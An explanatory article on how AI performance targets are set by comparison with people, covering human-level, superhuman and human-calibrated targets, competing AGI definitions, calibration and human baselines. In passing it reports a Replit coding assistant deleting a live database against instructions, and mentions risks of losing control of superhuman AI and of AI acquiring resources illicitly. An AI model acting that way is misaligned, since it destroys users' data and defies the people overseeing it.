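# Setting AI targets by human comparison: human-level, superhuman and human-calibrated performance

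## Three kinds of target measured against people

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often set targets for it by comparing it with humans. A hospital that wants software to read scans as well as its radiologists do has a human-level target. A laboratory that wants a program to beat the world's best Go players has a superhuman one. A transport authority may want a driverless car to crash no more often, and no more severely, than a competent driver. This third kind of target has no settled name. "Human-calibrated" is the closest label, but researchers also use the term in several other senses, so anyone who uses it has to say which one they mean.

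A target is a decision about what counts as success, and it differs from both a measurement and a training objective. Suppose an insurer wants software to settle home-insurance claims. Its target might be "at least as accurate as our own assessors", which a manager can write down before anyone has trained a model. The measurement comes later, when testers score the finished system and a sample of assessors on the same past claims. The sample's score is the human baseline, and all the assessors whom the sample represents are the reference population. The training objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the model's success at predicting assessors' decisions. Developers can train a model purely to imitate people and still hold it to a superhuman target. A very good measurement is also no evidence that the target was sensible.

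### The types of target

A system meets a human-level target when it performs as well as a specified group of people on a specified set of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point on its own, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and available tools. For example, an assessor in her first week and one with twenty years' experience would give different reference points. The target also concerns how well a system performs, not how it does so. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way they do; a system can have either without the other.

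A superhuman target asks for better performance than a named group of people, often the best experts or a large group working together. Both kinds of target can cover nearly all mental work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one far above that level across the board. Most targets in practice are much narrower. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes the prevailing habit in AI evaluation as trying to beat the human score on one task at a time, from language comprehension to StarCraft, and regards this as productive but limiting. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the natural reference point and proposes judging systems by how quickly they learn important new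 skills.

An absolute target is a required level of performance, such as a maximum failure rate, set without reference to people. Aviation has long used such targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The third target, human-calibrated performance, has two senses. In the reliability sense, a system succeeds if it matches people in how often and how badly it errs. A related but stricter target requires the system to make the same errors as people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for comparing AI models with human cognition, gives a model credit on each benchmark for reproducing typical human error patterns and marks it down otherwise. This scoring suits a scientist who wants a model of the mind but is a poor fit for an insurer, because it would mark down a system whose few mistakes were unlike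 a human assessor's.

In the confidence sense, a system succeeds if its uncertainty matches people's. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained language models to do this for judgements such as whether a comment is offensive. If three annotators out of five call a comment offensive, the model should answer "offensive" with about 60% confidence. The training reward depends on the gap between the model's confidence and the annotators' split, so the training objective is nearly the same as the target. This approach addresses a problem that Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) raised in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Calibration is usually measured by treating the majority's answer as correct. A model that always sides with the majority would then count as perfectly calibrated if it were completely certain,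 even about the comment that two annotators in five did not call offensive.

"Human-calibrated" can also describe a scale, which is a measuring tool rather than a target. Its units come from human results, such as the time people need for a task or the share of people who succeed at it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets its difficulty levels by a rule of thumb under which about one person in ten can solve a level 2 question, one in a hundred can solve a level 3 question, and the share falls tenfold with each further level. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to anchor such levels to the whole world's population, because human baselines often come from a narrow group of people. A developer could use such a scale to state any of the targets above.

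### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. It is an average, and it treats all errors alike.

Reliability covers how consistently a system succeeds, how well it holds up when conditions change, and how bad its failures are, none of which an average success rate shows. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew the idea from aviation, nuclear power and car-making and applied it to AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf by, for example, editing files or querying databases. If two agents each complete 90% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same recognisable tenth and the other fails at random, only the first agent's owner can tell which tasks to give to somebody else. A success rate also counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted database, and the researchers cite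 a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should turn out to be right. Rabanser and colleagues count calibration as part of reliability, under the heading of predictability. It should still be considered separately, because a system can be well calibrated but otherwise unreliable, or the reverse. Even a mediocre assessor has excellent calibration if his confidence accurately reflects how often he is wrong.

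Besides being well calibrated, useful confidence has to be higher on the claims an assessor gets right than on the ones he gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this property separately, as discrimination. An assessor who is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence on every claim is perfectly calibrated on average, but his confidence doesn't help anyone find the 8% that need a second look.

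### An invented example: the claims assessors

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's human assessors decide 92% of claims correctly and make one severe error per 1,000, such as refusing to pay a family whose house has burned down. An AI tested on the same claims decides 96% correctly, makes five severe errors per 1,000, and reports 99% confidence in every decision.

| Target | Requirement | The AI's result | Met? |
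|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level accuracy | Right in at least 92% of cases | 96% | Yes |
| Superhuman accuracy | Right in more than 92% of cases | 96% | Yes |
| Human-calibrated, reliability sense | No more than 1 severe error per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 | No |
| Human-calibrated, confidence sense | As unsure as assessors are, claim by claim | 99% on every claim | No |
| Absolute (one possible version) | No more than 1 severe error per 10,000 | 50 per 10,000 | No |

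The AI counts as superhuman because the insurer chose its assessors as a group for the comparison. If it had chosen its single best assessor, who is right, say, 97% of the time, the AI would have fallen short. The assessors make ten severe errors per 10,000, so they would fail the absolute target in the last row.

Whether the AI is an improvement depends on how much more harm a severe error does than a mild one. Out of 1,000 claims, the assessors get 80 wrong, 79 mildly and one severely. The AI gets 40 wrong, 35 mildly and five severely. Using the AI therefore means 44 fewer mild errors but four more severe ones, which is an improvement only if a severe error does less than eleven times the harm of a mild one. That may be true if a severe error just delays a payment slightly longer than a mild one does, but it is plainly false if a severe error leaves a family without a house. The accuracy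 figures don't show this problem, and a short trial might not either. If the insurer tried the AI on 200 claims, there would be a better than one in three chance of seeing no severe errors.

The gap between 99% confidence and 96% accuracy is larger than it looks. At 99% confidence, the AI should make about ten errors in 1,000 claims, but it makes forty, four times as many. The target in the table is stricter still, because it requires the AI's confidence to match people's judgments. On a claim for a burst pipe that may have been leaking for months, the assessors might split six to four. The AI reports 99% there too, just as it does on a claim that every assessor would approve at a glance, so a supervisor can't tell which decisions to check.

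Some real systems come close to this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering agents, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers above 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, and about 82% of them were correct. Constant near-certainty is evidently not universal among current models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated in the audit's clean condition, with 94.5% confidence and 94.8% of answers correct. It became somewhat overconfident in the condition with buried evidence, with 93.5% confidence and 88.9% of answers correct.

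### Where the targets came from

The earliest of these comparisons that people still argue over comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game, the imitation game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, which makes the man's success rate a human baseline. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The game does not reward superhuman skill. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent pauses for half a minute over an addition and then gives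 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. He expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. In this respect the imitation game is nearer to a human-calibrated target than to a human-level one, though it tests whether a machine behaves like a person in conversation, not whether it is as dependable as one at work.

The statistician Irving John Good went in the opposite direction. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined its subject as a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He saw little sense in stopping at the human level, because engineers who could build a machine of ordinary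 intellect could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, returned to comparisons with ordinary work. His 2005 "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces at length, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample list runs from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor. As MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes, Nilsson later asked only for the capability to automate the jobs, since many of them would disappear anyway. The word "acceptably" leaves open how many severe errors a machine may make and still count as doing the job, which is the issue that caused trouble for the insurer's AI.

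### Why the choice matters for alignment

Alignment is, broadly, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that researchers who use the word often disagree about what they are trying to align and what properties it should have. On the simplest view, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. This view still requires a performance target, which specifies how reliable the system must be and compared with whom. On more demanding views, meeting such a target shows less about whether a system is aligned, because it could outperform every expert at its task and still pursue something its makers never wanted.

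Targets affect what developers build. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models still invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The same problem could arise with the insurer's AI. If, in every 1,000 claims, it passed the 50 it was least sure of to a person, and it would have got 25 of those right and 25 wrong, its errors would fall from 40 to 15. But if referrals earn no credit, its accuracy would also fall, from 96% to 93.5%, and a developer who cared only about the accuracy target would remove the feature. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the dominant benchmarks score admissions of uncertainty, which they think would be more useful than adding more tests for hallucination.

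Targets also determine when a system is released and who profits. The insurer can launch its AI tomorrow under an accuracy target, but under a human-calibrated one, in the reliability sense, it has to wait until severe errors fall by four-fifths. Far larger sums have depended on the same type of comparison. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that the company's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI declaring that it has reached AGI. A panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

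Finally, choosing a target means accepting a level of risk. Matching the assessors' record means accepting one severe error per 1,000 claims, a rate that results from hiring, training and fatigue and that nobody may ever have chosen. An AI can also take on far more work than the people it replaces. At a million claims a year, the human rate would produce 1,000 severe errors and the AI's actual rate 5,000, and if those errors stem from a single flaw in one model, they may all fall on the same sort of customer. Superhuman targets add the risk of losing control of the machine, which Good recognized in 1965. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

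## Defining human-level and superhuman performance

The insurer could state a human-level target just by naming its assessors and the claims they handle. A general definition of human-level AI has to specify the people and tasks for nearly all mental work. The leading definitions disagree about which people to compare with, which tasks to include, what the work may cost, and whether a system must be able to learn new tasks. The same system can therefore meet one definition but not another.

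### What the leading definitions accept as success

The strictest definition in common use comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that kept this definition. The survey told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Machines could therefore meet the definition before any employer adopted them, but they would fail it if people remained better or cheaper at even one task. Forecasters often treat this definition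 as the human-level milestone, although "better" makes it a superhuman target.

An earlier questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also used the term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much lower bar. Machines only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to surpass any human in most professions within 2 or 30 years of that point. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence from the two sets of surveys therefore concern different events.

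Whether a definition requires machines to be cheaper than people also makes a large difference. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any price from AI that can do it for the price of hiring a person. A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to do one person's job would put nobody out of work, but it could still worry people who fear that it might acquire resources illicitly.

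OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The definition doesn't mention cost, and "most" allows for a good deal of work that the system can't do. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some abilities we associate with intelligence have no clear market value. They also point out that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and law or custom may prevent deployment however capable the system is.

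In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, likely marked the onset of AGI as its charter defines it, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). The summary of the Axios story *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes the milestone as the moment when AGI "equals human capabilities", which is a lower bar than outperforming people. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman added that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer, as one had under the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft. The charter includes no test for whether a model meets its definition.

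Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with five levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's written English only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at the Exceptional level, two levels above Competent, which they think best fits most other definitions.

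The ladder defines the people a system is compared with more precisely than the tasks it must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and they propose no benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, reports a further objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the ladder treats systems as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

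*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with one well-educated adult. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, with 100% signifying AGI. The abilities include mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the long-term storage of new memories. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for. It also does not require the combined knowledge of all educated adults, which no single person has. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

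*From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, equates its median-human AGI with the Competent level. The two differ slightly, because Morris and colleagues take the median only among people with the relevant skill. Most adults have never settled an insurance claim, so software that matched the median adult would be useless to an insurer, but software that matched the median assessor could do the job.

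*From AGI to ASI* requires an ASI to outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system should also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, it would have to improve on 200,000 person-years of work within about a year.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | What cost | Do or learn |
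|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 2017 and 2023 surveys | Human workers, no group named | Every task, ignoring any advantage of simply being human | Less than human workers | Do |
| AGI, OpenAI | "Humans", no group named | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Do, with high autonomy |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | The median adult among those with the skill | Most non-physical tasks | Not stated | Both |
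| ASI, Morris and colleagues | Every individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Not stated | Both |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Tests of ten mental abilities | Not stated | Both |
| AGI, *From AGI to ASI* | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| ASI, *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | No budget given; about a tenth of the time or less | Not stated |

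A hypothetical system does nine-tenths of all desk work slightly better than the median professional, without supervision, but it costs twice as much and remembers nothing from one week to the next. It fails the surveys' definition on cost alone. It probably meets OpenAI's definition if desk work makes up most of the value in the economy, and it probably counts as AGI in *From AGI to ASI*. It can score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale because it has no long-term memory storage. Its level on the ladder depends on whether it has really learned a skill that it forgets within a week.

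### Skills that develop unevenly

Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that the phrase "human-level AI" is misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms. If a system's skills improve at different rates, it will have the full set of human skills only once the slowest catches up, and by then many of the others will be far above human level. Grace gave the example of arithmetic, where any human-level AI built in 2015 would already have been far better than people.

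*From AGI to ASI* mentions more striking recent examples, in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Yet it describes current models as not yet general enough to be AGI, and predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

This argument is strongest against definitions that require human-level performance at every skill. If "most" tasks are enough, a system can qualify while still worse than people at some things and much better at others. The overshoot would also be smaller if the methods that improved the slowest skill had little effect on the rest, or if developers put most of their effort into the gaps. Even so, it is very unlikely that all of a system's skills would reach human level at the same time.

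A single score can hide this unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and compares the totals that different ways of averaging produce. One can raise each ability's score to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. With *p* = 1/2, low scores count for more and the total falls to about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the total zero. The fairest value of *p* depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A person who can't form new memories is severely disabled, but software might manage by keeping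 good notes in a file.

Human abilities are uneven too, so a system above the median on every ability would be a better all-rounder than most people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile that shows where a system stands among people on each of ten mental faculties. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching the capabilities of at least half the people in the sample. But if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on some mental tests tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be one in eleven.

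AI may therefore have important effects before it meets the definition of human-level AI. AI Impacts gives the example of AI that replaces every hairdresser because it is so cheap, even though its haircuts are slightly worse. To avoid this problem, human-level AI could be defined as "competitive with a human", even if it lacks some skills and has others far above the human range. AI Impacts doubts that this definition would be meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman.

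### People with better tools

*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that human performance is also a moving threshold, because technology, textbooks and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by inventing one and giving it the task. Limiting the experts to ten years and 2010 technology rules this out. For AGI, the comparison is with today's people.

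Education moves the human-level threshold even without new machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan notes that children now learn programming and calculus, which would have been impossible a few hundred years ago. Lupyan doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than past adults. Today's school-leavers would still score well above almost anyone alive in 1600 on a test that included calculus.

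The surveys' definition requires the machines to be "unaided" but doesn't specify whether the workers may use AI. Suppose the insurer's assessors get 92% of claims right by themselves and 97% right with an AI assistant. Software that gets 96% right on its own is superhuman by the first figure and below human level by the second. Morris and colleagues leave the general question open, but they suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an insurer deciding whether to replace its assessors should use the 97% figure if it could give them the assistant. Someone who wants to track AI progress over decades needs a human baseline with a fixed date and fixed tools, because otherwise a narrowing gap could mean either faster progress in AI or slower progress in people.

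Tools also complicate the machine's side of the comparison. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model may seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

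### The argument that "human-level" is undefined

Two papers from 2026 argue that loose wording is not the only cause of these difficulties. Besides its complaint about human variety, *The Relativity of AGI* argues that even a representative sample of people wouldn't provide a standard of generality, because people have adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at large calculations that are trivial for machines. The paper therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition. It argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use.

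It also offers a proof that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can overturn such a claim, if the change brings in tasks at which the system fails badly. The insurer can work out how much this matters for its target. Its AI gets 96% of claims right and has to get 92%. If a new type of claim appeared that the AI always got wrong, that type would have to make up more than 4% of all claims for the AI to miss its target. When only the mix of claims changes, a tiny change can reverse the result only if the system was already very close to the threshold, so a margin protects well. A margin helps much less if every claim changes a little, for instance because the insurer introduces a new form that the software misreads.

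*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the position of a government or other body that has to act on claims about AGI. It examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check it against five families of definitions. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological tests, levels of capability, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about machines replacing labour.

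The claim appeals partly because it combines a demanding phrase, "well-educated adult", with the easy requirement of "many" tasks. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the tally is only an illustration, and newer models might get different verdicts. The underlying criticism is that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side is allowed, and this doesn't depend on the tally.

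Both papers show that "human-level" is incomplete without further details, but neither shows that those details can't be supplied. The insurer's target specifies the people, the tasks and the score, and it could easily specify the tools and the budget too. Defining a target gets harder as the range of tasks grows, because there is no agreed list of all cognitive tasks or way to weight them.

### Planning and forecasting with a rough threshold

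An incomplete definition is good enough for some purposes. *From AGI to ASI* defends its loose thresholds using the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence. The score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. AGI and ASI are far apart on this continuous scale, so researchers can study how AI might get from one to the other without knowing exactly where either begins. Nobody can compute the score for a real system, so this defence supports general talk of "far above human level" better than it supports a claim that a particular model has reached AGI or ASI.

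Forecasters can also learn from a vague question if they keep asking it in the same words. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2060. A year later, that date moved to 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The 13-year shift is informative even if respondents disagreed somewhat about what "every task" covers, as long as they disagreed in much the same way both times.

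The individual dates are less reliable. The surveys also asked about the full automation of labour, which would require machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should be close to those for "every task". Yet in the 2023 survey, the date for even odds of full automation was 2116, 69 years after the date for "every task". The 2017 survey also found a large gap, with even odds of full automation 122 years away. Some respondents may have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions, or may have thought that jobs involve more than their individual tasks. A planner should test a decision against a wide range of dates. For example, if a university would redesign its courses whether the milestone came in 2035 or 2060, it can go ahead without a better definition.

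Rough thresholds work badly in laws and contracts, where somebody stands to gain from a particular reading. Computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". He added that the choice of definition could affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do. Even the expert panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have needed to decide how much work counts as "most" and which humans the system had to outperform.

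## Choosing the people to compare with and measuring them

An insurer that chooses its own assessors as the comparison must then measure how well they perform. It has to define which assessors count, sample them, test them under the same conditions as the software, score both by the same rules, and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Published human baselines often skip some of these steps. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews such baselines and offers researchers a reporting checklist. Romero and Martínez-Plumed summarise the faults found in the review: small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

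Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 papers that introduced tests of whether AI can answer questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, so at most 21 gave both. Only one stated a time limit. Some of the studies may have been careful, as Kang, Wang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell which. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also complain that many evaluations lack relevant human baselines.

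### Whom to test

The reference population should depend on the decision that the comparison will inform. If the insurer is deciding whether to replace its assessors, it needs a sample of the people who would otherwise settle the claims, roughly in proportion to how many each settles now. A target based on its three most senior assessors would be too high, and one based on students recruited online would be too low.

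A developer who wants to track general ability has no such obvious group. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want a wide range of people, but they limit age and education because they also want to predict how a system will cope with real situations, which draw on knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and through schooling. Romero and Martínez-Plumed would compare AI with everyone alive. They acknowledge that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier to reach.

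The choice of comparison group can change whether a system counts as above or below human level. Suppose 40% of educated adults can answer a certain kind of question, but only 20% of the world's population can. A system that gets 30% of such questions right is then below human level compared with educated adults, the group DeepMind chose, and above it compared with the world's population. Educated adults are closer to the people an AI would work beside, so they suit a human-level target for general office work. The world's population works better as a fixed reference point for a scale, as sea level does for mountain heights. Anyone can then place a narrower group, such as university students or claims assessors, on the scale.

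Whatever the population, the people who sit the test are usually those whom researchers can reach. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, includes a frank sample entry for an invented study. The testers in the example recruited 15 experts with relevant doctorates, partly through one company's network and through referrals from earlier participants. The entry discloses that 13 of the 15 are based in the United States. Citing Wei and colleagues, the paper recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

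Small samples are especially weak evidence about the best performers, which is a problem for superhuman targets. Fifteen experts chosen at random have about a 14% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of their profession, and raising that chance to 90% takes about 230 experts. Burnell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system reaches the 99th percentile of the sample rather than whether it beats the sample's best score, because the uncertainty in the best score is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

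### Estimating how the whole world would do

Nobody can give a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and Martínez-Plumed use language models to estimate the result. Their scale defines the difficulty of a test item as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at the item, B is a chosen base and L is the item's level. With B = 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, one that 1% can solve is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can solve is at level 3. (The rule of thumb in *General Scales*, whose rubrics the researchers reuse, would place the same items somewhat higher.)

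The human results come from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from its 2009 round
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14, from 2003 and 2011
- ICAR, a set of public-domain reasoning tests, with two large samples: nearly 97,000 people, most of them students and about three-quarters of them in the United States, and about 145,000 English speakers from over 200 countries
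- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 middle-aged and older adults took a two-minute reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 residents of Britain and the United States answered

None of these samples looks much like the world's population. For each question, the researchers therefore gave a language model the text, a description of the people tested, and the share who got it right. They asked the model to estimate what share of the whole world would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. One PISA question, for example, gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right, which would put the question at level 0.72 if the rest of the world were like those pupils. If a model estimated that only 8% of the world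 could answer it, the level would rise to 1.10.

The researchers checked the method on populations whose results they already had. They gave five language models the result for a subgroup, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the full sample's result. The table compares the models' answers with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup.

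| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation with true results, language models | Correlation with true results, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | Not given | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller average error than making no adjustment, and all five did worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. This comparison is rough, because the no-adjustment figures are averages over separate groups, but it gives little reason to trust the models with varied international data. The researchers also sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters. The correlation was about 0.59 in the cluster dominated by Western and English-speaking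 countries. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the predictions were almost useless for identifying hard questions. This gap is a serious defect in a scale that is supposed to represent everyone. Romero and Martínez-Plumed attribute it to cultural distance from the models' training data and expect better models to narrow it.

Even the good ICAR result is weak support for estimating how all of humanity would perform. Each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict, and everyone in that sample had taken the same test. Going from the people who took ICAR, many of them American students, to all of humanity is a much larger extrapolation, and there is no true answer to check it against. The logarithm also magnifies errors on hard items. An error of four percentage points hardly matters for a question that half the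 world can answer, but if the true share is 1% and the estimate is 5%, the level falls from 2.0 to 1.3.

The base is uncertain too. When the researchers fitted a separate base for each ability, they got about 32 for the volume of work an item involves and about 5 for knowledge. With those bases, an item that 1% of people can solve would be at level 1.3 for volume and 2.8 for knowledge. The scale may already be useful for ranking tests roughly by difficulty, but it can't yet show whether a system has met a target. The insurer doesn't need the scale, because it can test its own assessors.

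### Giving people and software the same test

Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions affect human scores. They recruited 153 people to answer 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing tests. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either both before and after the image or only after it. Accuracy on the same items rose from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest, and on one of the ten tests the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, thirteen beat the people who had only glimpsed the images, but only six beat those who had read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, so whether the other seven counted as "superhuman" depended on the conditions under which people were tested.

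The published human score on V\*, a test of spotting small details in large images, is 98.95%, but participants in Kang and colleagues' easiest condition scored only 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two figures come from different sets of items and answer formats, but part of the gap may be because the targets were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. If a human baseline is partly limited by the screen, any software that receives the full image will look better by comparison.

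Burnell and colleagues therefore want people to have the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the AI. Equal tools matter most in tests of memory, because software that can search the internet can look up answers instead of remembering them. The insurer would give both sides the same claim files and access to its policy records.

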